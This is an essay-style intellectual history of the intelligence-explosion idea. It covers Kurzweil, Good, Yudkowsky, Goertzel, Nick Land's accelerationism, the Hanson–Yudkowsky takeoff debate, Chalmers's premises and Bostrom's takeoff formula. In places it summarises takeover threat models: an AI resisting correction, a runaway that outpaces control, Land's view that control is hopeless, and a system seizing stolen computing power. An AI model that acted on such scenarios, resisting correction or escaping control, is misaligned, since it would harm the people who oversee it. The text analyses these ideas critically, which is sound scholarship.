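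The change took several years. In autobiographical blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had kept finding new justifications for his old plan before he admitted it was wrong. He concluded that the plan could have destroyed the world if it had worked.

Bostrom had reached part of this conclusion before Yudkowsky, in his comment for the 1998 symposium. He wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that nobody should expect it to rebel in favour of a worthier purpose. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though at the time he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. Yudkowsky's later argument also depends on the claim that well-meaning programmers could easily build something like it unintentionally.

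### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Most people who have heard of the singularity know it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. His central claim, the "law of accelerating returns", is that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of it to build the next. When one kind of technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil traces the same curve back through human evolution to the first living cells, and expects the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000. He predicts AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

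In a piece published by MIRI in 2007, Yudkowsky divided the field into three schools and gave each a modest core claim as well as the strong claim described earlier. The core claim of Kurzweil's school is that change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. For Good's school, it is the feedback loop itself. Kurzweil's acceleration has been under way for billions of years and does not require anyone to become smarter, while Good's begins only when the designers themselves improve.

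For this reason Kurzweil can offer dates, while Good's argument provides no basis for them. For the same reason, evidence against one idea may not refute the other. If chip progress stopped, that would count against Kurzweil's curve, but a machine that could improve its own software might still set off the loop Good described. Yudkowsky thought the core claims of the schools supported each other, and Kurzweil accepts both ideas. He expects human-level machines to redesign themselves faster and faster.

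Yudkowsky's views are easy to confuse with Kurzweil's. When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, a mistake he admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

The historical part of Kurzweil's case is the weakest. Becker argues that Kurzweil's chart of milestones reflects how people remember the past. Recent events seem more important and distant ones blur together, so almost any list of important events will bunch up towards the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fit his curve. Kurzweil found the same trend in lists from fifteen sources, but that is little help if their compilers shared the same bias.

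Becker also points out that exponential trends end. The human speed record rose steeply from the first steam trains until May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and then stood for decades. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one runs out. That has often happened in computing, but nothing guarantees that the replacement will arrive on time. Kurzweil also expected engineers to build AI by copying the software of the brain from detailed scans of living people. Scanners have so far improved much too slowly for that, and developers have instead made rapid progress by training neural networks.

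### The Summits, Thiel and DeepMind

The Singularity Institute brought these groups together at the Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford in 2006 and ran every year until 2012. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, More and Drexler spoke at the first. The organisers also invited sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the Summits and became one of the Institute's main donors. Yudkowsky had hoped for Silicon Valley money, but by the time he got it he no longer wanted to spend it on building an AI quickly.

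In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind in London, both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco. Legg had worked about ten years earlier for an AI company run by Ben Goertzel, another regular in these circles. Hassabis and Legg wanted to meet Thiel, and did so at a party at his house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, has said that he talked to Thiel about chess instead of asking for money straight away. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. The Summit thus helped to finance a company that set out to build human-level AI, although the people who ran the event had come to fear a hasty intelligence explosion. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

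In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Henry Farrell (2025) says he thinks the visions of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky helped to inspire the leading AI companies, and that the first breakthroughs might not have happened without those visions. He considers them closer to alchemy than to science.

### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Goertzel had been close to the Institute. In 2008 it joined his company Novamente in funding OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and gave him the title of Director of Research. The connection weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head. In 2010, after Goertzel blogged about his AI project, some of the Institute's supporters told him they hoped it would fail because an AI without a proof of safety would kill everyone.

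Goertzel answered in an essay republished by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel complained that he could find no clear written argument for it, so he put one together himself:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
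- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a fast takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it.
- A fast takeoff from an AI without a provably safe design would probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. Human values had changed many times and seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a fast takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected gradual progress towards that point. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, since nobody knew how to express "safety" as a precise mathematical goal.

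Goertzel wanted to build simple early systems, such as artificial toddlers and laboratory assistants, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go further. He also argued that delay would let people die every day of diseases that advanced AI could cure. Yudkowsky had made the same argument for haste ten years earlier. According to Goertzel, by 2010 the Institute's research group was doing no practical work on building general AI.

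Defenders of the Institute replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They worried less that good values would drift than that programmers would fail to put them in correctly at the start. Goertzel's evidence that human values have survived many changes does not address that worry, because it does not show that anyone can write them into a machine. His argument about gradual progress was stronger. Developers have since been able to study a long series of weaker systems, much as he proposed, although it remains uncertain whether what they learn will hold for far more capable ones.

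The Institute itself responded in January 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in writing. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with views they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel also accepted that human-level AI could well lead to an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Some readers could not see why he would still build AI. He and Muehlhauser disagreed about how likely the disaster was, and about whether researchers needed a theory of safe AI before they built anything or could only develop one by experimenting.

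The Institute held its last Summit in October 2012 and then sold the event to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. In 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had come to think that the word "singularity" had picked up too many other meanings, and advised people to forget it.

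## Nick Land's technocapital singularity, 1992–2017

In 1993 Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, used the word in another sense when he wrote of a "planetary technocapital singularity". He meant a process that nobody had designed and that had begun about five centuries earlier. Land sees in capitalism a machine intelligence that is still assembling itself, with people as its material for now.

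Land's essays of the 1990s are notoriously hard to read. They mix German and French philosophy with horror fiction, computer slang and invented words, and Land often asserts conclusions that other philosophers would argue for. Their main claim is fairly simple, though, and rests on one idea from engineering and one from French political thought.

### Feedback and "the process"

Land took the engineering idea of positive feedback from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near one value. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, positive feedback makes the sound louder with each pass until the system howls. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, was mainly interested in stability, and his followers tended to treat positive feedback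 as a fault that would wreck a system unless something checked it.

Nick Land's 1992 essay "Circuitries", collected in *Fanged Noumena*, separates circuits that stabilise a system, circuits that run away briefly and burn out, and circuits that keep running away because they redesign themselves as they go. Land objects that earlier cyberneticians overlooked the third kind, which is the closest he came at this stage to recursive self-improvement. But he gave no way of telling in advance whether a runaway will last, a question economists now try to answer by estimating r, the returns to research effort.

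The political idea comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In their view, capitalism pulls people and things loose from their traditional places, as when a peasant leaves the village to sell labour by the hour, a process they call deterritorialisation. They think capitalism also does the reverse, propping up families, nations and states to contain the results. They ask whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push deterritorialisation further, and they lean towards the second. They call this "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. They hoped that something freer than capitalism would result.

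Land treated deterritorialisation and positive feedback as the same thing. He had started out on the left, and an essay he wrote in 1988 still called for a feminist revolt against capital, as Tuomas (2022) notes in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital. By 1993 he had given up that hope and wanted "ever more uninhibited marketization", because he had come to see the market as the revolution.

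### "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown"

Land's 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. The intelligence does not exist yet, so all the labour, money and research that go into it have to come from the people it would replace.

Land's "invasion" from the future makes most sense as a claim about expectations. Investors pay today for the profits they expect from machines that nobody has built, and their money gets the machines built. Land himself set out this sober version in 2014. In his 1990s writing he often seems to claim that later states of the system really steer earlier ones, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

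Land credits the process with a drive of its own, even though the investors are people. He remarks that somebody who has $10 billion and works to double it can hardly want the things that the second $10 billion would buy. He infers that the urge to accumulate belongs to the circuit, and that the owner merely carries it out. The observation about consumption is fair, but people also pursue money for status and power, and a system that harnesses human motives need not have any of its own.

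Land used a theory about the origin of life to describe the place of human beings in the process. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In this theory, the components of DNA formed as parts of the crystals' machinery and eventually took over from them. Land quotes Moravec's *Mind Children*, which argues that another such change is now under way, with people in the position of the clay.

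"Meltdown", which Land presented at a Warwick conference in May 1994, opens with a history of the modern world in three sentences:

| Land's words | In plain words |
|---|---|
| "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity" | Technology and markets become a single process, which takes over the planet. |
| "as renaissance rationalization and oceanic navigation lock into commoditization take-off" | Around 1500, new methods of calculation and long-distance sea trade began to reinforce each other, and more and more things became goods for sale. |
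| "Logistically accelerating techno-economic interactivity crumbles social order" | Inventions and commerce speed each other up, and older institutions fall apart. |
| "in auto-sophisticating machine runaway" | Machines help to produce more advanced machines, and nobody is steering. |
| "As markets learn to manufacture intelligence" | Businesses start to make and sell intelligence itself. |
| "politics modernizes, upgrades paranoia, and tries to get a grip" | Governments grow alarmed and try to regain control. |

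A little later Land lists the years when the process speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps halve from 256 years to one, so the series runs out in 2012. Intervals also halve in Yudkowsky's argument about chip designers, but Land does not tie his dates to any event or measured quantity, and they seem to come simply from halving a number. He adds, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Two years earlier he had been more careful and allowed that AI might need a few decades to overtake biological intelligence.

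Land's predictions about how AI would arrive were better. While many companies were still building expert systems, which follow rules written by programmers, "Meltdown" backed "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks. Land expected it to be explosive, opportunistic and unpredictable. He also expected "Turing-cops" to police AI, an idea from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. They are part of what Land calls the Human Security System, which is everything people do to keep the process within limits they can live with.

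In late 1995 Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant formed the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of Warwick staff and students whose members included the critic Mark Fisher. In *#ACCELERATE#*, their 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing, Mackay and Avanessian recall that the group drew on rave music, drugs and films such as *The Terminator* as much as on philosophy, and that it sided with the Terminator. Members wrote "theory-fiction", which mixes argument with storytelling without marking which is which. They also used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. The money that DeepMind's founders raised through the Singularity Summit would be a fair example. Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, and the group broke up in the early 2000s, long before anyone in Silicon Valley took much interest in him.

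### Good, Vinge and Moravec

"Machinic Desire" came out in the same year as Vinge's paper on the singularity, which raises the question of whether Land was following Vinge or Good. The index of names in *Fanged Noumena* lists neither. Land certainly knew Moravec's book, and "Meltdown" quotes Drexler on machines built from single molecules. Vinge relied on Moravec and also discussed Drexler, so he and Land shared sources, but no direct link is visible.

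The index covers only one collection, and Land may have read Vinge without citing him. But he could also have taken the word "singularity" from physics, mathematics or Deleuze, and in "Meltdown" he uses it for several things besides the end of human rule.

### "Teleoplexy"

Twenty years later Land restated the theory in short numbered paragraphs, with much less horror fiction. "Teleoplexy" (2014), his essay for Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, begins with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. In outline it runs as follows:

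1. People produce more by taking a longer route. A fisherman who goes hungry for a day to make a net catches more fish for the rest of the year. Böhm-Bawerk called this roundabout production. It means consuming less now and putting the savings into better tools.
2. Saving belongs to economics and toolmaking to technology, but here they are a single activity. Land calls it "techonomic".
3. The activity feeds itself. Better tools leave more to save, and the savings pay for still better tools, so acceleration is what one should expect.
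4. Tools gradually stop serving any purpose outside the circuit. Companies build machines to earn the money to build more machines. Land coined the word "teleoplexy", from the Greek for purpose, for this twisting of means into ends.
5. What grows in this way is "indistinguishable from intelligence".
6. Markets already guide the growth through prices. In the end prices would direct capital into machines that copy and improve themselves, and the result would be an intelligence explosion.

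Step 3 has the same gap that Chalmers found in Good's argument. In standard economic theory, adding machines alone brings diminishing returns, and lasting growth depends on new ideas. Land concedes that explosions rarely last. He expects modern government's main business to be controlling this one.

Critics of capitalism have long made the complaint in step 4, that capitalism makes people serve their tools. Land calls this complaint the "Perennial Critique". He agrees that capitalism has this effect but does not join their protest.

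The argument is weakest at step 5, because the value of capital is a poor measure of intelligence. If a city restricts building, its houses become more valuable without anything becoming more intelligent. The step does have some support, since prices gather information that no single person has and competition eliminates worse methods, so a market does some of what an intelligent planner would do.

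Land knew that teleoplexy was hard to measure. Prices only compare things with one another, asset prices include guesses about the future, and any estimate of what the whole system is worth becomes part of the market being valued. He offered no measurement himself, but wrote that accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying", and allowed that the research might contradict him.

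Land thought that even a successful runaway might be hard to see. The law would still treat automated capital as somebody's property, and official statistics might count a powerful home computer as an ordinary consumer purchase. Large institutions might also alter the process. Land thought an explosion that came through the US National Security Agency would have some distinctive features. A state might even stop the explosion for the sake of a "friendly AI", an aim dismissed by Land, who was already disputing the orthogonality thesis.

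### Capitalism and AI as one process

Land (2014) said in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference talk that March, that only one question had guided his interests for twenty years. Two things have a teleological identity if they are heading for the same end.

Land saw a similarity between debates about AI and debates about free markets. Researchers who bolt simple robots together and watch complex behaviour emerge rely on the idea of unplanned order, as do economists who defend free markets. Land had met these ideas together in *Out of Control*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, and in work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. He also remarked that some people had gone from trying to build AI to asking how to protect humanity from it, which he found strikingly similar to what happens in arguments over free markets.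 The description fits Yudkowsky, though Land named nobody.

This is weak evidence. Ant colonies and stock exchanges both organise themselves, but that doesn't mean they are converging. In the talk, Land posed the idea partly as a question to the audience, but in a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, he said outright that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same phenomenon.

### Land's loop and Good's

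Good's loop begins with one machine and improves the design of its successors. In Land's, the whole economy improves, including its machines, its companies and its ways of raising money. In his account, AI is a late product of a loop that was running centuries before computers, so there is no first ultraintelligent machine to wait for, and no moment just before it when humanity might still decide whether to go ahead.

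Good's machines choose their own improvements, whereas in Land's account market competition determines which improvements spread. Companies with more productive methods grow, and others copy them. That takes time, because somebody has to build each product and see whether it sells. Markets could move at the speed Good had in mind only if machines did most of the inventing. A fast takeoff in Land's account therefore requires something like Good's loop of machine self-improvement within the loop of market competition.

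Good hoped that people would stay in charge of a docile machine. In Land's account, nobody can be in charge, because owners, engineers and governments are all either parts of the circuit or obstacles to it.

The two theories also require different evidence. Good's theory would gain support if AI systems measurably sped up the design of better AI systems, and lose it if the gains shrank with each round. Land's seems to imply that economic growth as a whole should keep accelerating. Growth did accelerate over several centuries, but the world economy grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in the decades that followed. Land could reply that the official figures miss the growth that matters. But if he can explain away any slowdown this way, the earlier acceleration is not good evidence for his theory either.

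The theories differ most clearly if a government builds a self-improving AI in a secret laboratory, with no customers and no competitors. Good would count that as an intelligence explosion like any other, while Land would have to count it as a detour, even if it changed the world just as much.

### Accelerationism and its critics

The critic Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He used the term to criticize the French writers of the 1970s who thought that capitalism would dissolve itself if it went far enough, and who therefore wanted it to get worse. Noys later described the Warwick version as "Deleuzian Thatcherism", because it started from a philosophy of liberation and ended close to the free-market politics of Margaret Thatcher.

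In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land does not try to avoid this charge. He argues that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing, because capitalism works by destroying its own earlier forms. The argument is consistent, but it abandons the hope of getting beyond capitalism that had made the French version attractive to the left.

Fisher, Land's former colleague, thought Land had kept only half of Deleuze and Guattari. They held that capitalism tears social ties apart but also keeps rebuilding them, and Fisher argued that it therefore cannot throw away its human face. Tuomas agrees that Land read them selectively, and adds that he dismissed their later warnings about deterritorialisation. Mackay and Avanessian give the best examples of what Land left out. The Warwick writers had looked forward to digital networks that would dissolve the human personality, but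 people used Myspace and Facebook to display their personalities. Land's theory allows for all this as a delay, but that explanation is awkward because the process was supposed to finish in 2012.

Ray Brassier, a former student of Land's who co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, raised a different problem in 2010. If the process dissolves human agency, nobody is left to accelerate it, and it makes no sense to urge people to try. By 2017 Land was describing accelerationism as capitalism's awareness of itself, which avoids the problem because he was no longer urging anyone to do anything. The objection still applies to his essays of the 1990s, in which he plainly recommends more markets. Brassier was also scathing about Land's later move to the authoritarian right, which he regarded as ordinary reactionary politics.

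In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to separate acceleration from capitalism in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, which founded a left-wing branch of the movement. They accused Land of confusing acceleration with speed, since capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions. They wanted the left to take over the technology capitalism had built and repurpose it for common ends, with a good deal of planning. Patricia Reed, a sympathetic critic who also wrote for Mackay and Avanessian, thought "accelerate" was the wrong word for this and proposed "reorientate".

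Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was artificial. He defined capital as anything that can reliably feed acceleration, so a left-wing accelerationism could never get far. This definition wins the argument but puts another of his claims at risk. If a planned economy turned out to be better at speeding up AI research, Land would have to call the planning "capital" and give up his claim that markets make the process intelligent. He also remarked that by 2017 the left-wing branch had mostly turned back into ordinary socialism, a claim that does not depend on his definition.

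In *On Nick Land*, McKenzie Wark (2017), a media theorist who had followed a similar path in the 1990s, points out that AI in "Meltdown" was still something people owned, and that Land never pursued the point. Capital became the only agent in Land's account. Land argued, both in 1993 and in "Teleoplexy", that ownership is becoming a legal fiction. This claim is hard to reconcile with the AI industry. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it mattered which people at which company gained control of a leading laboratory.

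Tuomas takes automation seriously and does not consider Land's idea of capital pure fantasy. But he objects that Land celebrates capital's acceleration and ignores its harms, above all the climate crisis. A process that damages the conditions it depends on may be the kind of runaway process that Land himself described in 1992, one that burns out.

One argument in the 2017 introduction holds up even if capital is not a mind. Land observes that thinking takes time, and that people tend to assume they will always have as much of it as before. If events speed up and institutions do not, there is less time for each decision, and by the time everyone agrees to act it is too late. Vinge had made a similar point about a takeoff that lasted less than 100 hours. Land concluded that control was hopeless and found this rather funny, while Yudkowsky and others who feared the explosion concluded that work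 on control had to begin long before the explosion started.

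## The explosion becomes a theory of danger, 2008–2014

Yudkowsky had feared a badly designed seed AI since the early 2000s, but in 2010 Goertzel still complained that nobody had set out the reasons clearly in one place. Hanson, Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro helped turn the fear into an argument with stated premises, although Hanson did so by attacking it. The finished argument combines a claim about speed, that a self-improving machine could quickly overtake everyone else, with a claim about goals, that it would probably resist any attempt to correct it.

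### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, in dozens of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff, in this case by a single AI project.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work, then described the real project he thought had come closest. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the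 mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do better than Engelbart's.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better screen or mouse speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work, and the thinking still happens in a brain that nobody can redesign. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group, gives Google as an example of a weak loop. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on web searches, and Google makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times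 as fast.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about computer chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, and then with sealed computers from 2018 whose design they could not inspect. He thought the 1998 computers would not slow chip design to anything like its 1998 pace. He had never worked at Intel and admitted that he was guessing. If he was right, the chip industry's steady growth came mostly from human thought, so it is a poor guide to what would happen once the designers themselves were improving.

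The two men also drew on different parts of history. Hanson counted at most three times when a burst of mutual improvement had substantially and lastingly raised the world economy's growth rate. Farming and industry each gave some groups an early lead, but others copied them, and no single group took over the world. He expected the next jump to spread through the economy in the same way. Yudkowsky preferred two older precedents, the first self-replicating life and the human brain. All known life descends from one ancestor, and chimpanzees gained nothing from the human brain. Hanson accepted that the winner had taken all in the case of life, but thought the gains from later jumps were shared more evenly because information leaked much more easily. Two or three events are very few to extrapolate from, and the two men had no agreed way of deciding which of them AI would resemble.

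Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to isolating their disagreement when Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor in a market pulls ahead. He argued that a lead will be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if firms share standards, need one another's products or can easily copy each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood this and did not see why AI systems would build on past success any faster than human teams with good tools.

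They also differed over what an AI would consist of. Hanson thought it would need a huge stock of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Many people would have to contribute to it, and they could trade the parts. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into the design of minds to matter more, and thought competing systems might be too different to exchange improvements. Developers have since combined fairly simple learning algorithms with an enormous quantity of human writing, which partly supports both views.

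Hanson suggested that people who feared a single dominant competitor should want more leaks and more shared standards. Yudkowsky objected that dominance itself did not worry him, since a mind far more powerful than any other could still treat people well if it had the right values.

Hanson also expected major change, as his forecasts of economic growth show. He and Yudkowsky could not settle whether a single project could grow faster than the economy around it, because neither had a measurement of how much a machine would gain by improving itself. One of Hanson's closing posts was titled "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky titled his next post "What I Think, If Not Why". They debated again in 2011, this time in person, and still disagreed.

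### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set aside the question of whether one project would pull ahead and asked only whether the explosion would happen. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

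1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, they will soon have AI+.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Each step assumes that no "defeater" stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. These definitions are cautious, since most believers in a singularity expected it much sooner. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

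Chalmers gives two reasons for accepting premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to do it much faster. Premise 2 holds only if people build the first AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction would not qualify, he points out, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

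Premise 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers said this was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. A journal then published comments on his paper by 27 authors, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad and others later did.

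Chalmers sorts the ways in which the explosion could fail into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would make the loop itself fail. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would make the explosion uninteresting. Machines might become extremely good at programming, for example, without getting much better at science or politics.
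- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, when people or machines do not want to build a more intelligent successor or actively prevent others from doing so.

He considered motivational defeaters the most likely. But when he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. A sufficiently intelligent system might also be unwilling to build a successor if it saw that doing so was against its own interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted successors might still build them, but only if it came first, since otherwise other systems could restrain it.

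### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the proportionality thesis into a question that evidence could answer. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. A system reinvests when it uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, and the return is the intelligence it gains. He called this microeconomics because an AI, like a firm, would look for the improvements that took the fewest resources and try to work around obstacles.

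Yudkowsky also refined his old comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products, and the reaction would have died out without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, because the reaction would not have had to wait for the late ones. An AI resembles the slow reaction if it must wait for new chip factories, and the fast one if it can rewrite its own software.

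Yudkowsky described three possible results. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability rises only with the logarithm of the effort invested. Millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one, so nobody would bother to build them. In "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually takes over the economy's cognitive work, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. In an "intelligence explosion", one system makes gains that it can reinvest at once, perhaps with stolen computing power, and is soon clever enough to design molecular machines. He imagined it doing this by predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without causing an intelligence explosion.

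His evidence for the explosion came mostly from evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, later advances should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took roughly two million years. Natural selection also kept enlarging the human brain even though brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so each enlargement was presumably still worth the extra energy.

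Yudkowsky then compared this with human technology. Farming, science and the computer all brought lasting gains, but their inventors could not use those gains to make brains larger or faster. The same was true of the chip designers he had used as an example in the 1990s. He argued that a machine that could improve its own hardware and algorithms should therefore grow much faster than human civilisation has.

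The evolutionary evidence is only suggestive. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, perhaps because our ancestors came to live in larger groups. If so, later improvements could have been much harder without taking longer. There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky discusses. Any species that can ask the question must come from a lineage in which intelligence kept rising, so its history is a biased sample. A change that evolution found easily might also be hard for an engineer. The comparison with technology is more persuasive, but it shows only that machines could improve in a way that people could not, and the size of the return remains unknown.

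In the paper, Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's use of past growth rates. According to the Lucas critique in economics, a relationship seen in old data may break down once its underlying causes change. Yudkowsky thought that replacing human researchers with machines would be such a change. He did not claim to have measured the returns. He wanted each side to write down a growth curve that historical evidence could contradict, and doubted that anyone could work out when an explosion would happen.

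### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) carried these ideas to a much wider public. Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

As before, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimisation power, the total quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort needed to raise I by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so the argument depends on how O and R change as the system improves.

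The optimisation power applied to improving an AI system comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which it contributes more than the other two combined. Beyond that point, any gain in the system's intelligence produces a proportional gain in total optimisation power.

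Suppose first that recalcitrance is constant, at k, and that all the effort comes from the machine, so O = I. Then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.69k, or every 18 months if k is 26 months. A much smaller k would make the takeoff fast even with a constant doubling time, and Bostrom allows for doubling times as short as seconds.

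For a case of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom starts with outside researchers who supply a constant effort, c, and double the system's intelligence every 18 months. A constant effort can produce regular doublings only if each unit of improvement keeps getting cheaper, so he sets R at 1/I. Before the crossover, when the machine's own contribution is negligible, dI/dt = c·I. At the crossover the machine contributes as much as the researchers do, and from then on:

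dI/dt = (c + I)·I

The table compares the two cases, using an 18-month doubling time for constant recalcitrance. The falling case starts twice as fast because the researchers are still helping.

| Intelligence, relative to the start | Time with constant recalcitrance | Time after crossover with falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 3 years | 12.2 months |
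| 8 times | 4.5 years | 14.9 months |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | just under 18 months |

The falling case reaches infinity at 18 months. Once I is much larger than c, the speed depends on I squared, so p equals 2 in the growth law from the first section. Bostrom offers the case as an illustration and expects physical limits to intervene. A practical limit would probably intervene much earlier, because for the tenth doubling the machine would have only about 18 hours to design, train and test its successor.

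Bostrom based the 18-month doublings roughly on Moore's law combined with software advances. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, objects that the resources going into chips have also grown, so recalcitrance may not have fallen as the example assumes. The correction is small for chips, since the Stanford and MIT figures on research effort lower p only from 2 to about 1.8. More seriously, a transistor count does not measure intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of ability, as in Vinge's half-joking law, the same history shows linear progress from growing effort, which means recalcitrance is rising.

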